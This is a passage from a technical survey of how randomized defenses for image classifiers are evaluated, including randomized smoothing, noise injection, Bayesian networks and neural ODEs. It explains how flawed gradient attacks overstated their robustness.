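Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. It resists small changes to the image because the noisy copies of the changed image are distributed much like those of the original. Most of them could have come from either image, so any network's votes on the two images will be similar.

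Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a bound of this kind. If the change has an ℓ2 length of at most α, the probability of any label changes by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.25 the bound is 0.38. A label that wins 90% of the noisy copies of the original image must still win at least 51% after any such change, so the vote cannot flip. In general, a label with probability p above one half is safe within the radius

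$$R = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\right)$$

and sharper proofs give a larger radius from the same noise. No future attack can break this guarantee, because it makes no assumption about how the attacker searches.

The argument does not work for SAP. SAP can produce only a finite set of outputs for a given image, and a slight change to the image shifts all of them. The sets for the original and changed images may not overlap, so the bound gives no guarantee.

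The guarantee has several costs:

- The network must classify noisy images well, which lowers clean accuracy. Pinot and colleagues report over 82% on CIFAR-10, together with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5.
- The provable changes are small. To cover a change of 8/255 to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image (a length of about 1.7) with the formula above, σ would have to be about 1.3 even if 99% of the noisy copies got the right label, and pixel values run only from 0 to 1.
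- Each prediction takes many passes, typically 100. The defender estimates p from these samples, so the proof holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the method abstains when the vote is too close.

Here the randomness is a way to estimate a deterministic function, the vote over all possible noise. Lucas and colleagues found that the proof no longer holds if every prediction reuses the same noise, because an attacker could then tailor a perturbation to that noise. In practice, though, PGD did no better against fixed noise than against fresh noise once the vote included about five copies.

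### Is EOT only a transfer attack?

Many random defenses have no robustness proof and don't take a vote over repeated runs, and evaluators usually test them with EOT. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) argue that EOT is a transfer attack. It computes its gradient from one set of random draws, or their average, but the defense then classifies the image with a new draw, which makes it effectively a different network.

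Yuezhang and Wei tested this on diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it before classification. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. When they fixed the random numbers and let the attacker use the same ones, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The image changes that EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with those found using the fixed random numbers. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking and that the remaining 23.7% is genuine.

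Lucas and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about the same type of defense. In their test, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise, so they credited most of the robustness to the clean-up step. Their attack was probably too weak. Yuezhang and Wei cite later evaluations with exact gradients in which the defense's accuracy fell from the originally reported 70.64% to about 46%, and another in which accuracy was 16.8% with the randomness controlled.

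The 23.7% comes from the fixed-draw attack, which no attacker can run if the defender keeps each fresh draw secret, as the usual threat model allows. The 59.3% from EOT is still a valid upper bound in that case, although Yuezhang and Wei expect EOT with many more draws to lower it. The fixed-draw figure shows how much protection would be left if the secrecy failed, for instance because the software reused a random seed. Evaluators should report both figures, because the EOT figure alone doesn't show how much of the protection depends on the draws staying secret.

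The objection applies mainly to defenses that predict from a single draw. When SAP averages 100 passes, EOT attacks nearly the same function that makes the prediction, so a mismatch between draws is unlikely to explain why the 2018 attack failed on the correct version. Noisy gradients are a better explanation. More draws would reduce the noise but take more computation. Dhillon and colleagues needed about six hours on eight GPUs to compute one gradient step for 512 images with 1,000 draws. The unpruned network's gradient doesn't have this noise and takes only one backward pass.

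## Checking noise learned in training: parametric noise injection and Bayesian layers

Stochastic activation pruning adds randomness to a finished network, so an attacker can bypass it by using the original network's gradient. A designer can instead train the network with noise switched on and let training set the noise's strength. The network might then learn weights that resist attack, making the noise only part of the defense. In their original tests, two designs of this kind beat adversarial training, one of them by as much as 18 points. Part of such a gain can come from noise that misdirects the attack or from a badly tuned baseline, so an evaluator has to subtract both effects.

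### How parametric noise injection works

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add Gaussian noise to the weights of every layer and learn how much noise each layer gets. In place of a weight v_i, the network uses

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of all the weights in the layer and α is a single learned coefficient for that layer. The network draws new noise on every pass, at test time as well as in training. A ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, has 20 of these coefficients. Each starts at 0.25, so at first the noise is a quarter as large as the spread of the weights.

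Gradient descent adjusts α along with the weights, using the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}$$

Each update shrinks the noise coefficient α if the sampled noise raised the loss and enlarges it if the noise lowered the loss. Under ordinary training, all 20 coefficients fell below 0.01 because noise makes the training images harder to fit, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%.

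Rakin and colleagues therefore combined parametric noise injection (PNI) with adversarial training. Their loss gives equal weight to clean and adversarial images, and PGD attacks the network with its noise on. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, a ResNet-20 with PNI reached 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 45.94% under seven-step PGD. With adversarial training alone, the same network reached 83.84% and 39.14%, so PNI added 6.8 points under attack and about one point on clean images.

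They repeated the comparison on seven networks, and also attacked each PNI network with its noise switched off. The table shows accuracy under seven-step PGD:

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
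| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, 2 times as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

The gain with the noise on varies from 1.4 to 7.7 points and shows no clear pattern with network size. Rakin and colleagues ran each test five times and found very little spread, but they seem to have repeated only the attack, on a single trained network. Training the network again might change the gains by a point or more. Without noise, a ResNet-20 needs 16 times as many weights to reach about the same robust accuracy, while PNI adds only 20 parameters.

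### Does the noise regularize the network or obstruct the attack?

Noise during training is an old way to regularize a network, which means keeping it from fitting chance features of its training images. If PNI worked this way, it would improve the weights themselves, and some of the gain should remain with the noise off. This held on clean images, where the PNI networks with their noise off beat the baselines in all seven cases, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Under attack, they fell below the baseline in six of the seven. The standard ResNet-20 lost about 14 points under attack when the noise was switched off, twice the gain that PNI had shown.

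The learned coefficients fit the same explanation. After adversarial training, the first five layers of the ResNet-20 had coefficients between 0.05 and 0.77, twelve layers had coefficients below 0.01, and the other three had coefficients of about 0.03. A coefficient of 0.77 means the noise is about three quarters as large as the spread of the weights. If the noise acted as a general regularizer, it would presumably be useful in more than a few layers.

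Rakin and colleagues also tried training with the noise turned on for the weight updates but off for the PGD attack. All but one of the noise coefficients fell to nearly zero, and the other rose to 5.9. Accuracy was 71.0% on clean images and 18.1% under PGD. So training kept moderate noise only when the noise was also on during its own attack, which suggests that the noise lowers the training loss mainly by disrupting PGD. This is a poor control, though, because the training evidently went wrong.

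Rakin and colleagues argued that gradient masking did not explain PNI's robustness. PNI showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and its accuracy stopped falling at about 40 PGD steps and was still above the baseline's at 100. If random gradients were the reason for the robustness, they argued, more steps would eventually break the defense. But more steps may not break it, because each PGD step has a fixed size and uses only the sign of a noisy gradient. Unless the steps are small, a long attack can keep moving around a mediocre point indefinitely.

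The black-box tests of PNI are also weak evidence. A PNI version of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 75.1% accuracy on adversarial examples made from the plain network, and the plain network kept 75.2% on examples made from the PNI version. PNI's gradients therefore produce examples that transfer about as well as ordinary ones, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. But both attacks were too weak to reveal a difference of a few points. A query attack on 200 images succeeded 57.7% of the time against PNI and nearly 80% of the time against the baseline, but randomness hinders such attacks even when the network is no more robust.

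Rakin and colleagues do not report the two attacks that matter most here, EOT and a transfer attack from the PNI network with its noise off, like the one that broke stochastic activation pruning. Accuracy measured with the noise off is not a substitute, because the deployed network keeps its noise and may resist some of the examples that fool the network without it. Until someone runs both attacks on the same networks, the one-point improvement in clean accuracy is better supported than the 6.8-point improvement under PGD.

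### Noise on features: random self-ensemble and Learn2Perturb

Random self-ensemble, an earlier design, adds Gaussian noise to the features before every convolution and averages the predictions of several passes. The designer sets the noise level by hand and trains the network with the noise on, without adversarial training. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tested RobustNet, a network with the same design. Averaging PGD over ten noise draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws helped less and less. They concluded that the noise obscures RobustNet's gradient by randomizing it. The averaged attack still did not defeat the network, so either some robustness remains or a better attack is needed.

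Their other experiments show why the network needs the noise during training. On a VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, adding weight noise of standard deviation 0.01 only at test time barely reduced clean accuracy and gave no robustness. At 0.02, accuracy fell to chance. A network trained with weight noise could tolerate a standard deviation of 0.07 and became more robust, though less accurate on clean images. They also found that feature noise worked best before every layer, whereas PNI's training removed nearly all the weight noise from most layers. The two results are hard to compare because the noise, the networks and the attacks all differ.

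Learn2Perturb, a 2020 design, adds noise to the features of each layer, as random self-ensemble does, but learns the noise levels. Training alternates between updating the noise and updating the weights. Learn2Perturb needs the same checks as parametric noise injection.

### Adv-BNN: learning a distribution for every weight

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. The designer chooses a prior, a broad guess about the weights, and training updates it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training data. To classify an image, the network draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting class probabilities.

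Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, here an independent Gaussian for each weight with a learned mean and standard deviation. Training then balances how well networks drawn from q fit the data against how far q strays from the prior. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, put the worst allowed version of each image into this objective. Written as a loss, it is

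$$\min_{q}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where N is the number of training images, p in the last term is the prior, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that weakens the last term when it would otherwise dominate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. For a single weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior centered at zero with standard deviation s, it is

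$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

This term keeps the noise from shrinking to zero. With s = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, it equals 0.82 for a weight with σ = 0.05 and rises to 2.31 if σ shrinks to 0.01. PNI has no such term, which is one reason its coefficients could fall to zero.

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 0.035, slightly more than 8/255, Adv-BNN raised accuracy under PGD from 31.1% to 45.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.7%. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet at epsilon 0.016, it raised accuracy under PGD from 12.4% to 30.2%. Adv-BNN has twice as many parameters and needs only 10 to 20 forward passes per prediction.

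Their attack drew one new set of weights at each step. They reasoned that the noise would cancel over many steps, and accuracy hardly changed when they went from 20 steps to 1,000. But if the true slope for one pixel is 1 and a single draw adds a random error with standard deviation 5, the sign of the gradient is right only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws cuts the standard deviation to 1, and the sign is then right 84% of the time.

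### What an averaged attack and a better baseline left of the gain

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attacked the released network with gradients averaged over weight draws at each of 150 steps. He also tuned the adversarial training of the non-Bayesian network, and trained a new Bayesian network against the averaged attack. Problems with the published code limited him to STL-10, a set of 96-by-96 photographs in ten classes with only 5,000 training images. The table combines his results with the original baseline:

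| Network | Clean | Epsilon 0.035, one draw per step | Epsilon 0.035, averaged | Epsilon 0.07, one draw per step | Epsilon 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | – | 7.0% | – |
| Adversarial training, tuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

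The first row comes from Liu and colleagues. The first two networks have no randomness, so there is nothing to average.

At epsilon 0.035, Adv-BNN's claimed gain was 10.2 points. The averaged attack removed 7.3 of those points and the better baseline removed another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind the baseline. At 0.07, the claimed gain was 14.1 points. The attack removed 12.5 and the baseline 3.8, leaving Adv-BNN 2.2 points behind. Most of the claimed gain came from the weak attack, and Zimmermann found no strong evidence that the Bayesian network was more robust.

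This comparison is slightly unfair to Adv-BNN, because the tuned baseline lost 9.3 points of clean accuracy to gain its 3 or 4 points of robust accuracy. Adv-BNN has six points more clean accuracy than the tuned baseline and nearly the same accuracy at epsilon 0.035. Linear interpolation between the two baselines, at Adv-BNN's clean accuracy, gives a robust accuracy of 28.5% at the smaller epsilon and 8.3% at the larger. Adv-BNN exceeds these by 1.8 and 0.3 points. It may therefore offer a slightly better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but the improvement is far less than ten points.

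Zimmermann's last network is a fairer test, since its clean accuracy is within a point of the tuned baseline's. It beat that baseline by 0.6 points at epsilon 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. Zimmermann trained it with the attack that had broken the original, which made the Bayesian network more robust at both limits. He doubted that its small advantage over the baseline was significant and thought the choice of training settings could explain it. The single-draw attack still overstates this network's accuracy by almost 18 points at epsilon 0.07.

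### The theory that Bayesian networks are robust by nature

Adv-BNN relies on adversarial training, and Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian network without it had no defense. Adversarial examples transferred easily between such a network and an ordinary one, causing about 85% of the accuracy loss of a direct attack. Other researchers nevertheless claimed that Bayesian networks resist attacks without adversarial training, and Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

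The argument for Bayesian layers assumes that natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values. If a network fits every image on the sheet perfectly, its loss is zero there and can rise only in directions that leave the sheet. Training data don't constrain the network in those directions. For every very wide network whose output rises in one of them, there is another whose output falls and that fits the data equally well. Averaging over the posterior could cancel these opposite changes.

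In the limit of infinite width, the Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a model whose average prediction has the form

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_{n} c_n\,K(x, x_n)$$

where the x_n are training images, the c_n depend only on the training data, and K measures the similarity of two images. Suppose K is a function g of the dot product x · x_n, and v is a direction at right angles to the sheet. The slope of each term along v is then

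$$c_n\,g'(x \cdot x_n)\,(v \cdot x_n) = 0$$

because v is at right angles to every training image. For example, if all the data lie on the line where two pixels are equal, then v = (1, −1) and v · x_n is the difference between two equal pixels. Similar arguments cover the other common choices of K.

In this ideal case the protection can be real and not merely a hidden gradient. With the popular squared-exponential K, moving a distance t off the sheet multiplies the whole average prediction by a positive factor that depends on t, so the sign of the prediction never changes. But the theorem needs strong assumptions:

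- The network is infinitely wide and its weights have independent Gaussian priors.
- The sheet is flat, a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for curved sheets, but do not prove it.
- Predictions average over the exact posterior, and practical methods only approximate it.
- The network has close to zero loss on all natural images, not just on the training set. Otherwise an attacker can still follow the gradient along the sheet.

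The theorem also covers the slope only at images on the sheet. PGD usually starts from a random point off the sheet, where the slope isn't necessarily zero.

Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and attacked them at epsilon 0.1. Under fifteen-step PGD, the ordinary network kept 33.4% accuracy, while a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method available, kept 86.4%. The Bayesian network's clean accuracy was seven points lower than the ordinary network's. Its accuracy under one-step FGSM was 87.6%, so PGD lowered it by only 1.2 points more. They noted this small difference without concern, but it is a standard warning sign that an attack is failing.

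### Errors in the attacks on Bayesian networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the public code behind four papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks, including the work of Bortolussi and colleagues. They did not dispute the theorem, but they found mistakes in the experiments, and the robustness disappeared when they fixed them.

The first mistake occurred in all the code they examined. A Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax to them, so the code applied softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.23, and its output can't exceed about 0.232. This confines the loss to a narrow range and weakens the attack.

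The code's second mistake was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of computing the loss of their averaged prediction. For example, with two classes and three weight draws, the draws might give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 at one point near the image. Their average is 0.60, so the label is right, but the average loss is 3.14 because one network is almost certain of the wrong class. At another point, all three draws give 0.4, so the label is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.92. An attack that maximizes the average loss ends at the first point and fails. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.51 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so an attack that maximizes this loss ends at the second point and succeeds. The usual EOT formula, which averages gradients, has the same weakness. So does Zimmermann's attack, and a corrected version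 might lower the Adv-BNN results further.

The code behind the theory's experiments had a third problem: very large scores made the gradient exactly zero for many images. After Feng and colleagues rescaled the scores and corrected the other two errors, the reported MNIST accuracy under 40-step PGD at epsilon 0.3 fell from 97.0% to 2.2% for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network and from 93.8% to 0.1% for a network trained with variational inference. These tests used a larger epsilon than the 0.1 in the results above, so they do not directly refute those results. But Feng and colleagues also attacked their own networks at smaller epsilons and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian ones.

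Another paper had attacked a single randomly drawn network with steps tens of thousands of times larger than epsilon. The fourth paper claimed that a Bayesian network's uncertainty could flag adversarial examples. Its code clipped noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixels ran from 0 to 255, which made the comparison images nearly identical. The code also left the normalization layers in training mode, which could have let the detector use batch statistics to tell clean images from adversarial ones.

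### Attacking four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks, without adversarial training, using four methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from the posterior by a simulated random motion. With enough computation its samples follow the true posterior, but it is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand parameters.
- Parameter-space variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, as Adv-BNN does.
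- Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and treats each random pattern as a draw from the posterior.
- Function-space variational inference chooses the distribution of weights by its effect on the functions the network computes.

Their PGD took 40 steps with ten weight draws each, followed the loss of the averaged prediction, and scored the result over 100 draws. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255:

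| Network | Clean | FGSM | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Parameter-space variational | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

Under FGSM alone, the last method appears to gain 20 points. Under PGD, all four networks are within about a point of each other, and all score worse than random guessing. Better inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not help, at least on the small network where Feng and colleagues could run it. With this method, the network kept 0.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network, and 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, compared with 8.0%.

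Bayesian uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks either. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50% on this measure and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Under an attack aimed first at the label and then at the uncertainty, the three methods that need less computation scored between 17.5% and 28.9%, so they were mostly rejecting the clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 60.2% on MNIST, and only the MNIST score was better than chance.

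That exception comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters, and larger ones are impractical to train this way without a supercomputer. Adv-BNN doesn't provide the missing evidence for larger networks, because it replaces the original images with adversarial ones during training. Feng and colleagues point out that its weights therefore no longer approximate the posterior for the original data, so even the small gain that may remain is weak evidence about Bayesian inference itself.

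## Checking layers computed by a solver: neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models

The errors in the attacks on Bayesian networks were coding mistakes, and fixing them was enough to test those networks properly. Attacks on neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) and deep equilibrium models (DEQs) can have the same kind of error even when the code is written carefully, because a numerical solver computes the layer's output and a second procedure often computes its gradient. If the two disagree, the attacker follows the gradient of a slightly different network. The designers of both models had reason to expect robustness, since engineers have long known how to build systems in which small disturbances die out.

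### What the two layers compute

A residual network, such as a ResNet, adds a correction f(z) to its features z at each block. A neural ODE treats each such block as one coarse step along a continuous path. A small network f with weights θ gives the speed and direction in which the features change:

$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t), t), \qquad z(0) = z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z(T)$$

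The output is the path's position at time T, which is often set to 1. In a classifier, convolutional layers come before the neural ODE, and a linear layer turns its output into class scores.

The path usually has no formula, so a solver approximates it. Euler's method follows the current direction for a fixed step h, then recomputes the direction. With h = T = 1, it takes a single step and the layer is an ordinary residual block. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f several times per step for greater accuracy. Adaptive solvers adjust the step size as they go. Dopri5, a common one, computes two answers of different accuracy at each step and uses the difference as an error estimate. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, it retries with a smaller step.

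A DEQ starts from a network that applies the same layer over and over and feeds in the input x each time, so z_n = f(z_{n−1}; x). If the states settle down, they reach a fixed point

$$z^* = f_\theta(z^*; x)$$

A DEQ solves this equation directly, usually with Broyden's method, which improves an initial guess of zero using an approximate matrix of derivatives. The model behaves like an infinitely deep network, but training it takes only as much memory as a single layer.

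### Getting a gradient out of a solver

The most direct way to get a neural ODE's gradient is to treat each solver step as a layer and backpropagate through all of them. With fixed steps, this gives the exact gradient of what the network computed, but it has to store every step. The adjoint method saves that memory by solving a second differential equation backward in time. Write a(t) for the gradient of the loss with respect to z(t). Then

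$$\frac{da(t)}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{T} a(t)$$

and solving from t = T back to t = 0 gives the gradient at the input. This describes the ideal path, which may differ from the path the solver took.

For example, take dz/dt = −5z over one unit of time. The exact solution multiplies the input by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which is also the slope from an exact adjoint. Ten Euler steps of size 0.1 multiply the input by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. One Euler step of size 1 multiplies it by −4, so the exact adjoint gives a gradient with the wrong sign for a network that runs this single step. An adaptive solver adds another problem because its steps depend on the input. A slight change to the image can make the solver take an extra step, causing a small jump in the output that the gradient does not show.

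For a DEQ, implicit differentiation gives the gradient at the fixed point without tracing the solver's route there:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\left(I - \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{T}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}$$

Researchers call this the exact gradient. For example, if f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, the fixed point is 2x, and the formula correctly gives its derivative as 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

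The formula assumes that the solver has reached a fixed point. Suppose that f(z; x) = −1.1z + x and the solver applies f eight times, starting from zero. The fixed point is x/2.1, so the formula gives a slope of +0.48. But each application overshoots the fixed point by more than the last, and after eight the state is −0.54x, so the actual slope is −0.54. An attacker who uses the formula therefore moves the input in the wrong direction. Broyden's method would solve this easy equation at once, but on a harder one it can also stop far from a fixed point.

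The alternative is to unroll, which means applying f a few more times to the state the solver returned and backpropagating through those applications. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it follows operations that the network can perform.

### Why stable dynamics should help, and where the argument stops

The equation dz/dt = −5z is stable, so differences between inputs die out. If an attacker shifts a feature by 0.1, the output shifts by only 0.00067 after one unit of time. But a final layer with weights 150 times larger turns that back into 0.1. The equation shrinks the distance between classes by the same factor, so ordinary training is likely to produce such weights.

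A more useful design gives each class its own resting point. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable resting points at +1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. A feature that starts at 0.1 or 0.3 is within 0.003 of +1 by T = 5, so the layer suppresses small changes to a feature of 0.3. But the boundary between the classes is still at 0, and an attacker who moves a feature from 0.1 to −0.1 gets an output near −1. Because the layer doesn't move the boundary, the convolutional layers in front of it still determine how large a change the attacker needs.

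Stable dynamics also shrink the gradient. At a starting point of 0.3, the slope of this layer's output is about 0.0017 for T = 5, and each further unit of time divides it by about seven. At T = 10 it is below one ten-millionth, and solver errors can easily exceed it. Longer integration therefore makes the layer look steadily more robust to a gradient attack, even though the same set of features still leads to the wrong class. An evaluator has to test whether changes to the image can push the features across the boundary.

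### Neural ODEs beside networks of equal size

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with ordinary convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters and the same training. They trained each network three times. They solved the equation with Euler steps of 0.1 and backpropagated through the solver, so their gradients did not have the mismatch described above.

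Their explanation for robustness was that two solution paths of a differential equation never cross. With a single feature, the path of a slightly altered input stays between the paths of its neighbors. But the neighbors can move apart. Paths of dz/dt = +5z never cross either, and their distances grow by a factor of 148 in one unit of time. With two or more features, paths can pass around each other, so there is no sandwich at all. The general bound, which the paper gives in an appendix, is

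$$\|z_1(t) - z_2(t)\| \le e^{Ct}\,\|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\|$$

where C limits how fast f changes with z. It allows exponential growth.

Yan and colleagues then proposed TisODE, the time-invariant steady neural ODE. It removes the dependence of f on t and adds a penalty on movement after time T:

$$L_{ss} = \sum_i \left\| \int_T^{2T} |f_\theta(z_i(t))|\,dt \right\|$$

If f doesn't depend on t, a path that starts at a later point on another path follows the same curve with a time shift. A small penalty then guarantees similar outputs for the two starting points. This guarantee covers only perturbations that move the features along their own path, which is one curve in a space with thousands of dimensions, while an attacker can move them in any direction. The penalty is also zero when f is zero, and the layer then passes every perturbation through unchanged.

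The table shows accuracy under PGD on the images each network classified correctly before the attack. All networks were trained on clean images and on copies with random noise. The ImageNet subset has ten classes.

| Test | Ordinary network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, epsilon 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, epsilon 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
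| ImageNet subset, epsilon 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The gains on MNIST and SVHN are large. On the ImageNet subset, the neural ODE's gain is about as large as the spread between training runs.

The baseline has as many parameters as the neural ODE but does less computation, because it applies its block once and the solver applies its block ten times. To equalize the computation, Yan and colleagues also compared a neural ODE solved in 20 Euler steps with a network of 20 residual blocks that shared their weights. Under FGSM on MNIST, the neural ODE's lead was 5.6 points at epsilon 0.15 and 3.7 points at epsilon 0.3, compared with 20.1 and 18.1 points in the main experiment. Repeating the same block many times therefore seems to explain most of the advantage, at least against a one-step attack. Under PGD at epsilon 0.2, the neural ODE kept 11.8% accuracy and the repeated residual network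 kept 4.8%.

The paper also includes a small test of adversarial training on MNIST, with training images made by FGSM at epsilon 0.3. The ordinary network then scored 98.4% under FGSM but 5.3% under PGD, so it had learned to resist little beyond the one-step attack. Under PGD, the neural ODE scored 12.3% and TisODE 78.9%. The TisODE result is striking, but the network was trained on a weak attack, and none of the paper's tests included a transfer or query attack, which would work without the network's gradients.

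Kang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival design, later tested TisODE on CIFAR-10 under PGD at epsilon 0.1. Its accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 3.2% for an ordinary neural ODE and 3.1% for the network without an ODE layer.

### A provably stable network that a different attack broke

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a more stable neural ODE and then showed why its robustness was an illusion. Their block has two groups of features, x and z, that drive each other:

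$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{T}z - \gamma x)$$

where σ is an activation function that always increases and γ is a small damping factor. Using the same weights W in both equations, with opposite signs, keeps the system from running away. Without the activation and the damping, the total size of the features stays exactly constant.

The theorem guarantees that the output change stays within any chosen bound, however long the equation runs, if the input change is small enough. It doesn't specify how small, so it doesn't show that the layer tolerates a perturbation of 8/255. In the simplified system without activation or damping, an input perturbation of length 0.1 still has length 0.1 at the output.

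Huang and colleagues trained two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. SONet uses the stable block throughout, and SOBlock is a ResNet-10 with only its first layer replaced by the block. Both used Dopri5 with a tolerance of 0.1. They compared these with a ResNet-10 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. Epsilon was 0.031, about 8/255.

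| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | C&W | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

Under 20-step PGD, the two ODE networks seemed to beat adversarial training by 16 or 17 points with no loss of clean accuracy. SONet's accuracy fell 37 points when the attack ran longer, so the short attack had not converged. SOBlock resisted the longer attack, but C&W reduced its accuracy to zero. SPSA, a query attack, was weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected, but far stronger than PGD against SOBlock.

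To find the cause, they trained networks with different solvers, using a much larger base network than before. The second pair of columns is for an ordinary neural ODE without the stabilizing weights.

| Solver | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | Neural ODE, 20 steps | Neural ODE, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step of 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runge–Kutta, fixed step of 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
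| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.2% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.9% | 46.2% | 36.2% | 7.8% |

Only networks with adaptive solvers resisted PGD, and two other adaptive solvers gave similar results. Huang and colleagues concluded that the adaptive steps distort the gradient, more so at larger tolerances. They recorded the steps during an attack and found that the steps shifted. At a tolerance of 0.001, Dopri5 took three steps after one PGD iteration and four after 1,000.

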